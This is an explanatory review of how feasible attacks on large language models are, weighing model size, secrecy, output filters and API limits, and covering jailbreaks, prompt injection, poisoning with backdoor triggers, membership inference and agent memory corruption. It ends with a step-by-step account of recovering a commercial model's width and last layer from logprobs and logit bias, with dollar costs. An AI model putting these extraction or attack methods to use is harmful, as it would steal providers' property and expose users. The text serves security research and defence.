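# Are large language models hard to attack in practice? Model size, output filters and the feasibility of theoretical attacks

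## What it means to attack a language model, and what stands in the way

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software builds an answer by picking one piece at a time. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually in the billions. Companies sell access to such models, and other firms build them into e-mail assistants, customer service and programming tools.

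To attack a language model is to make it, or the service around it, reveal or do something its operator meant to prevent. The attacker may want the model's weights, a private record from the training data, or instructions for a crime. Researchers disagree about how much of this works outside a laboratory. In a widely cited 2023 survey, Yao and colleagues judged that attacks which extract a model or its parameters had remained mostly theoretical, and they attributed this to the models' size, secrecy and censored outputs.

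### From a request to an answer

When a customer types a question into a chat service, the service usually adds a system prompt before the question and sends both to the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, hidden from the customer, that set the model's role and limits. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) cites the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which ran to 1,700 words and included an instruction not to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary.

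The tokens pass through the network, and out comes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This example uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" and an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens. The logits below come from a four-word example in the same textbook, without its least likely word.

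| Token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.48 | −0.73 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.36 | −1.03 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.16 | −1.83 |

The last column holds the logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Each one equals its logit minus 1.93. Anyone who sees the logprobs therefore also knows the logits, up to a single constant shared by the whole vocabulary. Only one step of computation separates the logits from the weights that produced them.

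Next the software picks a token. Always picking the most likely one makes the text dull and repetitive, so most services sample from the probabilities instead, choosing "all" 48% of the time and "your" 16%. The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 60% and "your" falls to 7%. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the network produces a token that marks the end.

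An output filter may then check the finished answer. This is a separate system, often another language model, that classifies text as harmful or acceptable and can block it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes such detectors in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and notes that some also screen the user's input.

### Weights in hand, or only a text box

An attacker who has a model's weights can make a white-box attack. The main advantage is the gradient, which shows how changing each token of an input would raise or lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can use it to guide the search for a damaging input instead of guessing. NIST defines white-box access more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but computing gradients requires only the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends inputs and reads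 outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use only the ordinary interface.

Some of these interfaces, or APIs, return logprobs along with the text, and some let the customer set the temperature or raise and lower the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker who wants the probability of "the" in the example above needs only one request if the API returns logprobs. With sampled text alone, the attacker has to repeat the request and count how often "the" appears. The standard error of a share p after n trials is √(p(1−p)/n), so estimating this one probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,300 requests.

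Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it. Users can reach a closed model only through its provider, but some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. This lets a customer change a closed model's weights without seeing them. Attackers can also develop attacks on open-weight models, and these sometimes work on closed ones.

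### What attackers are after

Parameter extraction, the most literal kind of theft, means recovering some or all of a model's weights from its answers. It is often a first step, because an attacker who succeeds can then mount white-box attacks.

An attacker may want a model's abilities without needing its exact weights. In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and, without permission, trains another model on them to copy its abilities. Writers use the term "model extraction" loosely. For example, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to copying behaviour, recovering training data and stealing prompts. A claim that model extraction is easy or hopeless therefore means little unless the reader knows what is being extracted.

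Some attacks target a model's training data. Models memorise some of this data, and an attacker can try to get them to reproduce it word for word. In membership inference, the attacker only tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Even that can do harm. If the data came from a medical study of patients with a rare disease, for instance, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. Training raises the probability a model gives to the texts it was trained on, so a common test is to check whether the probability of a text is unusually high, which suggests that it was in the training data.

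Other attackers act before the model is trained. In data poisoning, they plant documents in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers collect more text from the web than anyone could read through. NIST notes that a dataset may be published as just a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, where a particular word or phrase triggers the bad behaviour and the model otherwise acts normally.

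A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was built to refuse, and the attacker is the user. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form the model can understand but its refusal training never covered, such as a less common language.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party, and the victim is the person the model works for. For example, an assistant that reads its owner's e-mail will also read a stranger's message, which may contain text written as commands. This weakness is basic to the design, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens. Usage of the term also varies. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count commands typed by the user as "direct" prompt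 injection and treat jailbreaking as one possible aim of it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks, instead separates the two by route, with jailbreaks coming through the user and injections through outside data such as web pages and files. The second usage is more helpful for asking who can attack whom. The same taxonomy found 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking across 712 papers and 472 mentions of prompt injection across 192, so research has focused much more on attacks by users.

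Hijacking matters most with agents, systems that use a language model to plan, keep a memory and operate tools such as browsers or payment services. A successful attack on a plain chatbot produces bad text, while one on an agent can also delete a file or transfer money. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document picked up in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and steer an unrelated session weeks later.

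### Where each barrier acts

Five things stand in the attacker's way, each at a different point on the path of a request.

| Barrier | Where it acts | What it may obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Size | In the network itself: more numbers to recover, more computation per run | Parameter extraction; white-box searches that run the model many times |
| Secrecy | Around the provider's servers and documents | White-box attacks; attacks that need the architecture or the training data |
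| Refusal training | In the weights, from the last stage of training | Jailbreaks; some hijacking |
| Output filter | After sampling, before the user sees the answer | Jailbreaks; leaks that the filter can recognise |
| Limits on the API | At the interface | Parameter extraction, distillation, membership inference, automated searches for jailbreaks |

Refusal training and output filters are easy to confuse because both look to a user like a service declining to help. Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers first train a network to predict text, then to follow instructions, and finally to prefer some answers over others. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the last stage with a question about how to embezzle money, for which the training data holds two possible replies, one that declines and one that starts explaining. Training adjusts the weights to favour the reply that people marked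 as better. A downloaded model therefore includes the tendency to refuse, and whoever has the weights can try to train it away. An output filter runs separately on the provider's machines, so it isn't part of the download.

Releasing a model's weights therefore removes secrecy, the API limits and the provider's filter. The model's size and refusal training remain as obstacles, but the downloader can change the refusal training.

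These five obstacles do little to prevent poisoning. None of them stops an attacker from altering a web page that a developer's software will later collect for training, though secrecy about which pages it collects may help the developer a little.

An old rule of computer security is that a system should stay safe even when attackers know its design, and that its protection should rest on something small and replaceable, such as a key. A model's architecture is clearly part of its design, but its weights are harder to classify. They are secret like a key, but enormous and very expensive to replace once they leak. Secrecy and API limits can still make an attack harder, though not impossible. NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits, and that restricting what an API returns also makes it less useful to honest customers.

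### Possible and feasible

Computer security measures how much a barrier hinders an attacker by its work factor, which is the money, time or computation needed to get past it. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. A person typing one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a program testing a million a second needs less than half a second. The attack is possible in both cases, but whether it is feasible depends on the attacker's equipment and the value of what the password protects.

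A work factor computed this way assumes that the attacker can do no better than try every possibility. An attacker who steals a note with the password on it needs almost no effort. Language models are very vulnerable to such shortcuts because nobody can list all the inputs that might work, and someone may find an easy attack the day after a calculation shows that the search would take years.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, carry the idea over to jailbreaks. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal under a stated budget. If that budget is ten tries, a model that gives in at once and a model that gives in on the tenth try get the same score, although the second costs the attacker ten times as much. They propose to count arithmetic operations instead. One run of a model takes roughly

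$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens.

Two attacks on a model with 8 billion parameters illustrate the formula. The first puts the request into a ready-made template and reads an answer of 250 tokens, which takes 4 trillion operations. The second, a white-box attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to append to the request. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, each step tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which they count as three more runs of the model. With inputs of 100 tokens, a step takes about 210 trillion operations, some fifty times as many as the template attack, but a chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second can complete it in about two seconds.

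If the model were a hundred times larger, each step would take a hundred times as long, about three and a half minutes on the same chip, and the weights would no longer fit on one chip. This is a real barrier, but it grows more slowly than the barrier from lengthening a password, because doubling the parameters only doubles the compute per step, while each added letter multiplies the number of guesses by 26. Size could protect more strongly if larger models also took many more steps to attack, but only experiments can show whether they do. A black-box attacker doesn't need to supply this compute, because the provider runs the model and charges by the token.

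That attacker measures difficulty in money. If a jailbreak works once in a thousand independent tries and each try costs one cent, a success costs ten dollars on average, even though a 0.1% success rate looks reassuring in a table of results. An attack that always works but needs a million dollars of computing is out of reach for most people. If the provider closes an account after twenty failed attempts, the jailbreak's chance of success per account is about 2%. The attacker then needs about fifty accounts per success, and the work factor depends mostly on how hard it is to open a new one.

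## The claim that most attacks stay theoretical, and the reply

In *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) gathered 281 papers, most of them from 2023. In Finding V, they reported little research on model extraction, parameter extraction or the extraction of other intermediate results. They described this research as "primarily theoretical", with few implementations and experiments. They didn't explain what the intermediate results are, but they probably meant quantities that a model computes internally, because elsewhere they name gradients as something an extraction attack may seek.

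Yao and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that most attacks stay theoretical. Models have so many parameters that traditional approaches become "less effective or even infeasible". The owners of the most powerful models keep the weights and other details confidential. Providers also censor outputs strictly, which hampers even black-box attacks by limiting what an attacker can learn from the responses. Yao and colleagues introduced the first reason with "We believe" and tested none of the three. Their abstract repeats the points about size and confidentiality but leaves out censorship.

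Finding V combines an observation about the literature with a guess at its cause. The observation was fair for late 2023, but the cause may instead be that researchers couldn't afford the research. Das, Amini and Wu (2024), in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, found that researchers had designed most attacks for relatively small models, and they partly blamed the price of access to commercial ones. Yao and colleagues give computing costs as the likely reason for a different gap, the shortage of work on how a model's architecture affects its safety. If extraction papers were scarce because university budgets are small, their scarcity is weak evidence about what a rival company or a government could do.

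### What each reason needs

The case from size can start with counting. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they hold 2.8 trillion bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so an attacker who sees only text needs at least

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12}}{16.6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}$$

tokens of answers to pin down every weight, assuming that the weights contain no redundancy. That is 170 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of ten dollars per million, the bill comes to $1.7 million. Real text is fairly predictable and carries far fewer bits per token, so the true minimum is several times higher. Even so, a rich attacker could pay it, and it grows only in proportion to the model.

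After buying the answers, the attacker faces the harder task of working out which weights would have produced them through many layers of nonlinear functions. Counting bits gives no method for doing this. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of attacks on agents, found no work that had recovered all the parameters of even BERT, a 2018 Google model with 340 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. This supports Yao and colleagues' pessimism about full recovery but counts against their explanation. Attackers were already unable to recover a whole network at BERT's size, so the growth in models since then can't be the main cause.

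Larger models also cost more to copy. An attacker who gives up on getting the weights and trains a substitute model has to pay for that training, and *Navigating the Risks* reports that this cost has led attackers of commercial models to target parts of a model. The general argument from size therefore holds only if the attacker wants the whole model or something about as expensive.

Secrecy is a better defence against attacks that need access to a model's internals. A white-box search for a damaging input needs the weights. Attacks on training data often depend on internal values too. According to *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), studies of membership inference and of attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces personal traits from a model's behaviour, commonly assume access to probabilities, loss values (measures of how badly a model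 predicts a given text) or gradients. Deployed services often return only the final text, which makes such attacks less feasible.

This argument assumes that the target is a closed model and that no substitute would serve the attacker just as well. The first assumption is false for a large part of the field. Yao and colleagues' own table of twelve popular models marks six as open-source, including Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. One of the six, PaLM, is marked by mistake, since Google never released its weights. The second assumption has to be tested empirically, and it is false whenever an attack developed on an open-weight model also works on a closed one.

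Secrecy is a slightly odd reason to expect extraction in particular to fail, since attackers try to extract weights because the weights are secret. Confidentiality makes extraction harder only where it also hides something useful to the attacker, such as the architecture or the probabilities behind each token.

The third reason, censorship, means output filtering. It's the least developed of the three, but a decent argument supports it. An attacker who tries to infer a model from its answers observes the model and the filter together. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a provider can handle a flagged answer, which are to mask the offending words, generate a new answer, or refuse. All three spoil the attacker's data, because the attacker may mistake the filter's output for the model's. The problem is worse with agents. *Navigating the Risks* gives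 the example of WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing. Its model receives search results along with the user's question, so the attacker doesn't control or even know the full input.

An output filter protects against extraction only if it interferes with the answers the attacker needs. It does this with jailbreaks, because the attacker wants the forbidden answer itself. But an attacker who wants to reconstruct weights or copy general abilities can ask about cookery and long division, and a filter that looks for dangerous content would not block the replies. A limit on the API, such as withholding logprobs or capping the number of requests, would hinder this attacker. Filters can also leak private information. Yao and colleagues describe research on "privacy side channels", in which attackers exploited components such as data filtering and output monitoring to extract private information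 at a much higher rate than from the model alone.

### What the same survey counts as working

Finding V closes a section that mostly describes successful attacks. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make models produce consistently negative or flawed outputs across various tasks. They report numerous studies that extracted training data, some of it personal. In another study, researchers used language models to infer the location, income and sex of real Reddit users from their posts, with high accuracy. Yao and colleagues also list many ways to jailbreak models, including automated searches and models trained to jailbreak other models. They cite a test of 51 applications built on language models in which 17 had vulnerabilities, 16 of which let an attacker run code on the application's server.

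Many of the jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT, a closed service whose provider restricts its answers. Two of the three reasons in Finding V, secrecy and censorship, therefore apply fully to ChatGPT. If either were enough to keep attacks theoretical, these jailbreaks should not have worked. The two reasons can at most explain why some attacks fail, and only when combined with further details about what those attacks require.

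The survey doesn't show that larger models are generally harder to attack, either. Yao and colleagues report that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, but their passage on defences cites studies in which larger models generally resisted adversarial inputs better. Both may be true, since the attacks are different.

Finding V therefore covers a small group of attacks, those that target the model itself as property. It doesn't support the idea that most attacks on language models are theoretical, and the authors didn't claim that it does.

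### How later surveys changed it

Later surveys largely agree with Yao and colleagues about full recovery of the weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* calls complete parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Unlike Finding V, it adds that partial recovery of key components can enable targeted attacks or give a competitor an advantage. Carlini and colleagues had already recovered the last layer of a commercial model in 2024. Chu cites the same result in 2026 and lists model extraction among the threats to agents without calling it theoretical. The facts about full recovery barely changed between these surveys, but the later ones also counted partial recovery.

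*Privacy in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar claim about privacy in a subsection titled "Impracticability of Privacy Attacks". It points out that an attacker with black-box access may recover only a few pieces of training data, and it calls the motivations of some attacks dubious. It argues that attribute inference, the reconstruction of text from its numerical representation and the reconstruction of training data from gradients make sense only in limited settings, such as federated learning, where several parties train a model together and exchange updates. This criticism is narrower than Finding V and better argued, because it addresses who would carry out each attack and where.

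Both sides can quote the survey by Das and colleagues. It calls the white-box access that some attacks assume "sometimes impractical", criticizes the lack of research testing attacks on very large models, and concludes that language models are "highly vulnerable". These statements are compatible because a model can be protected from gradient attacks when nobody outside the company has its gradients, yet still be vulnerable to a cleverly worded request.

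Two surveys from May 2025 look harder to reconcile. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that effective measures exist against most attacks, while *LLM Security* (2025) finds that only a handful of defences are highly effective. Much of the conflict comes from the standard used for effectiveness. The second survey reserves "highly effective" for defences that can be strengthened to match the attacker's sophistication, and it concludes that informed and skilled attackers can exploit the limits of most others. A defence that stops last year's published attacks could fail this standard but meet a looser one. The stricter standard is better for judging feasibility, at least where the attacker has a reason to adapt.

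The sources also disagree about whether extraction and inference attacks will become less successful as models develop. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* predicts that these attacks will succeed less often as models generalise better and repeat less of their training data, but Chu and the survey of model extraction cite evidence that memorisation grows with model size.

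### Attacks that work but go unused

Sceptics can also argue that the attacks work but nobody uses them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found no real incident that stemmed from gradient computations or adversarial examples (inputs with small, calculated changes that make a model misjudge them). They also studied data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

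They also described Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning works best in the last layers, which few events reach. The system combines the layers' results and delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which part to fool. A successful academic attack on one isolated neural network is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could get through the whole system.

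Their explanation is that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a real attacker picks the cheapest strategy that reaches the goal. Researchers rarely measure that cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers used the number of queries instead, which can be misleading, as a 2021 phishing contest shows. The winning team fooled the detector with 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. For a criminal whose phishing page will soon be blocked, the third-place team's attack was probably better.

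*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also questions the risk from attacks that others had presented as practical or real, most of them from a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. It argues that some of these attacks wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants, that ordinary security measures would largely stop others, and that some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious intent. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) extends the criticism to the era of language models, concluding that a decade of research on adversarial robustness has yet to show much practical impact.

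This is good evidence about the systems studied, but they were phishing and spam classifiers, and the data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An attacker can simply type to a chatbot, which takes less effort than computing gradients or disguising a web page to evade a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues were also cautious about the claim in their title. They ended their presentation of the paper by answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and a victim may never learn how an attacker constructed an input.

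The sceptics make two separate arguments, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. Yao and colleagues called extraction theoretical because almost nobody had made it work. Apruzzese and colleagues discussed attacks that researchers had made work many times but that criminals seemed to ignore. A successful laboratory demonstration therefore refutes only Yao and colleagues' argument.

### The reply

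The reply begins in Yao and colleagues' own survey. In their suggestions for future research, they observe that many weaknesses of language models extend weaknesses in older machine learning. They write that traditional attacks "can still be effective against LLMs" with the right adjustments, and the adjustment they name is to the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Changing it means giving the attacker a different goal, or different knowledge or abilities, when the original attack isn't feasible.

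The textbook membership inference attack uses the model's probabilities. If the API hides them, the attacker can look for a test that uses only the model's final answers, and Yao and colleagues cite one that needs only the predicted label. Similarly, in model extraction, an attacker who can't recover every weight may settle for one layer, or for the model's behaviour in one field. The adapted attack may not succeed, but the failure of an attack in its original form is a poor guide to whether the attacker's target is safe.

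The economic argument of Apruzzese and colleagues also supports this side. If attackers take the cheapest route, the work factor for a goal g is the minimum over all the attacks that achieve it:

$$W(g) = \min_{a \in A(g)} c(a)$$

Here A(g) is the set of attacks that reach the goal and c(a) is the cost of attack a. Suppose that recovering a model's weights would cost a competitor ten million dollars, while training an acceptable copy on the model's answers would cost one million. A barrier that doubles the cost of recovering the weights leaves W at one million. Size, secrecy and filters protect against an attacker's goal only if they raise the cost of every route to it. This follows from the sceptics' own premise.

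An attack can also do harm without fully succeeding. A researcher may aim to recover all of a model's weights, but an attacker may have little use for them. *Navigating the Risks* describes a project that trained small models to take over the specialised coding abilities of an OpenAI model, and another that recovered a commercial model's decoding algorithm, the procedure by which the software chooses tokens. It adds that small thefts could have wide effects because many agents are thin layers of prompts on top of the same few commercial models. Parameters or abilities stolen from one of these models might help an attacker against every agent that uses it. The paper presents this as an unstudied risk and cites no case of it. Partial success clearly matters for privacy, because a single leaked medical record harms its owner even if the other billion documents stay hidden.

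Finally, defenders of attack research argue that publication makes systems safer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that closed models may receive constant updates and patches as new attacks appear. If so, a published attack may be rare in real incidents partly because it was published. This is plausible but very hard to check, because providers often don't report such changes and nobody can observe the crimes that a patch prevented. A sceptic can instead argue that the attack is rare because no criminal was interested in it.

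The practitioners' view falls between the camps. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their systems with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. All six sets of assumptions applied somewhere in practice, but attack research often assumed access to information that real settings frequently don't offer. That is a reason to redo many attack studies with less information rather than to dismiss the attacks.

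### Can attack research settle the matter?

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models than they were with image classifiers, which raises doubts about both sides' claims. In the older research on image classifiers, an attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, so anyone could check the result. Even this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

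Jailbreaks illustrate all three problems. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and attackers can type anything, so there is no natural limit on inputs that would make results comparable. Automated searches perform badly because text comes in discrete pieces, and human experts still find better attacks. This fits the experience of Apruzzese and colleagues, whose contest teams relied on expertise alone. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some implementations count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, which inflates the attack's score. The judge's errors can also favour the defender. An output filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly by blocking what the judge would have flagged, while missing everything the judge misses.

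Membership inference and poisoning attacks are also hard to test. To test membership inference properly, a researcher needs texts that were in the training data and comparable texts that weren't. Developers rarely publish their data, so some researchers collected the second group afterwards. If those texts are newer, for example, an apparently successful attack may only be distinguishing old documents from new ones. A rigorous test of poisoning requires training the model with and without the poison, and one training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars.

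These criticisms of attack papers also apply to claims that attacks are infeasible. If researchers can't measure success reliably, they have as little basis for calling an attack infeasible as for calling it feasible, and a low success rate may mean only that nobody searched well for an attack that works.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies that defenders of the field could make. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Another is that stopping jailbreaks might be simpler than protecting classifiers, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent questions. Others argue that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues grant that such systems have clearly protected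 users, but warn that secrecy and complexity prevent outsiders from testing them. They also agree that newer models resist attacks better on average, but say the worst case has barely changed.

That last distinction explains much of the disagreement. Someone worried about casual misuse can reasonably focus on the average attempt, but the worst case matters more for a weapon recipe, where one success among many thousands of attempts may be enough. Rando and colleagues still accept attack research for two purposes, exposing real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and ask authors to state which one a paper serves. By that standard, showing that a deployed product leaks data is worthwhile even without a precise definition of harm.

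Another complaint is that the field produces too many attacks relative to defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences the ratio was 2.1 to 1. In the review devoted to membership inference against language models, it was more than five to one. Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to an uneven burden of proof. An attack only has to break one version of one model, perhaps in favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold against every adapted attack. Companies also keep many of their protections private, so the published record probably makes deployed systems look weaker than they are.

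Researchers have certainly published many attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* extracted 2,521 distinct groups of attacks from 932 papers that appeared between early 2023 and mid-2026, and found that researchers often rediscover the same attack with slight variations and give it a new name. But the uneven burden of proof that Zhang criticises is partly inherent to security, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to consider all of them. One demonstrated attack refutes a claim that a system is secure, but it doesn't establish how many people could repeat the attack, what it would cost them, or whether they would bother. Attack papers often leave readers to assume the worst on these points.

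### Where the two sides part

Much of this dispute turns on questions of fact:

- How much of a closed model's weights can an outsider recover, and how fast does the cost rise with size? Finding V predicts that older methods will break down. The reply needs only a useful fraction.
- How close to the original is a copy trained on its answers? If it is close, keeping the weights secret protects much less of their commercial value.
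- Do attacks developed on open-weight models carry over to closed ones? The argument from secrecy requires that they mostly don't.
- Are larger models harder to fool, and do they also absorb poison and memorise private text more readily? Yao and colleagues cite studies that point in both directions.
- How many of the answers that an attacker actually needs does an output filter block, and what does it cost to get past one?
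- Which attacks do people use against language models today? Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence on phishing and spam supports a preference for cheap tricks, but it can't show which tricks are cheap against a chatbot or an agent.

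## Can anyone recover the weights of a large closed model?

Before large language models became commercial products, researchers had already copied whole neural networks from their outputs, almost bit for bit. Those networks were tiny and used an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. An attacker could change an input very slightly, measure the change in the output, and work out the weights from the slopes and the places where the slopes changed.

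*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists five reasons why these methods fail on commercial language models. These models take discrete tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount. They use activation functions other than ReLU. They contain attention, normalisation layers and residual connections, which the existing attacks can't handle. Their APIs return numbers of limited precision, which hides small changes in the output. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network these methods have extracted.

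Yao and colleagues named only the last of these obstacles. The other four would remain even for a language model with a few thousand parameters, so it isn't surprising that nobody had recovered all of BERT either.

### Working backwards from the logits

Carlini and colleagues targeted the output end of the model instead of trying to recover all of it. Just before a model produces logits, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with h columns and one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the results.

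The number h is the model's width and is much smaller than l. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so it computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. The logits are therefore highly redundant, and an attacker can measure the redundancy.

Suppose the attacker sends n different prompts and sees every logit each time. Put the hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and the lists of logits as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

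$$Q = WH$$

Every column of Q is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most h, however many prompts the attacker sends. If W and H both have rank h, which requires at least h prompts, the rank of Q is exactly h. This is because a W of rank h sends only the zero vector to zero, so it can't turn independent hidden states into dependent lists of logits. The attacker keeps sending prompts until new answers stop adding to the rank.

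Here is a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, answering three prompts:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\2&1&5\end{pmatrix}}_{H}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\2&1&5\\3&4&10\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

The attacker sees only Q. Its third column is twice the first plus the second, and any further column would also be a linear combination of the first two. Q therefore has rank two, from which the attacker can infer that the model's width is two.

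The same data reveals most of the layer. The first two columns of Q equal WG, where G is the small square matrix formed by the first two columns of H. The attacker knows WG but not G. A model whose last layer was WG, and whose hidden states were all multiplied by the inverse of G, would produce exactly the same logits, so the calculation can't distinguish the two models. This is what "up to a linear transformation" means. For LLaMA 7B, G has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million entries and W has 131 million, so about an eighth of the information in the layer stays undetermined.

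Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle remove about half of this ambiguity but, under some formal assumptions, could not remove the rest. They also suggest that an attacker might be able to identify G because providers often store each weight in just 4 or 8 bits. Probably only one choice of G would give weights that all fall on the permitted values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

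Rounding errors obscure the rank of any real Q, so the attacker computes its singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. In tests on six open models, this method found the width to within 1 for five models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. After fitting the best G, the typical error in a recovered weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. The attack was as accurate on LLaMA 65B as on LLaMA 7B.

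### From a thought experiment to a bill

No commercial API known to the researchers returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of tokens they chose. Together, these features were enough to recover every token's logit relative to that of a reference token. In the earlier example with "all", "the" and "your", the logits of "all" and "your" were 1.2 and 0.1. If a customer adds 10 to the logit of "your", its logprob exceeds that of "all" by 8.9. Subtracting the 10 gives −1.1, the original gap. A large enough bias brings any token into the top five, so each request can reveal the relative logits of four new tokens alongside the reference token.

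For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, recovering the whole layer would take about 4,096 × 100,000 / 4 ≈ 100 million simple requests. Each request can be only a few tokens long and can cover several prompts, which makes the attack more feasible. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried it on five of the company's models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
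|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To protect the weights, the researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total, and then deleted the data. The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore an estimate, and it covers only one version of the model.

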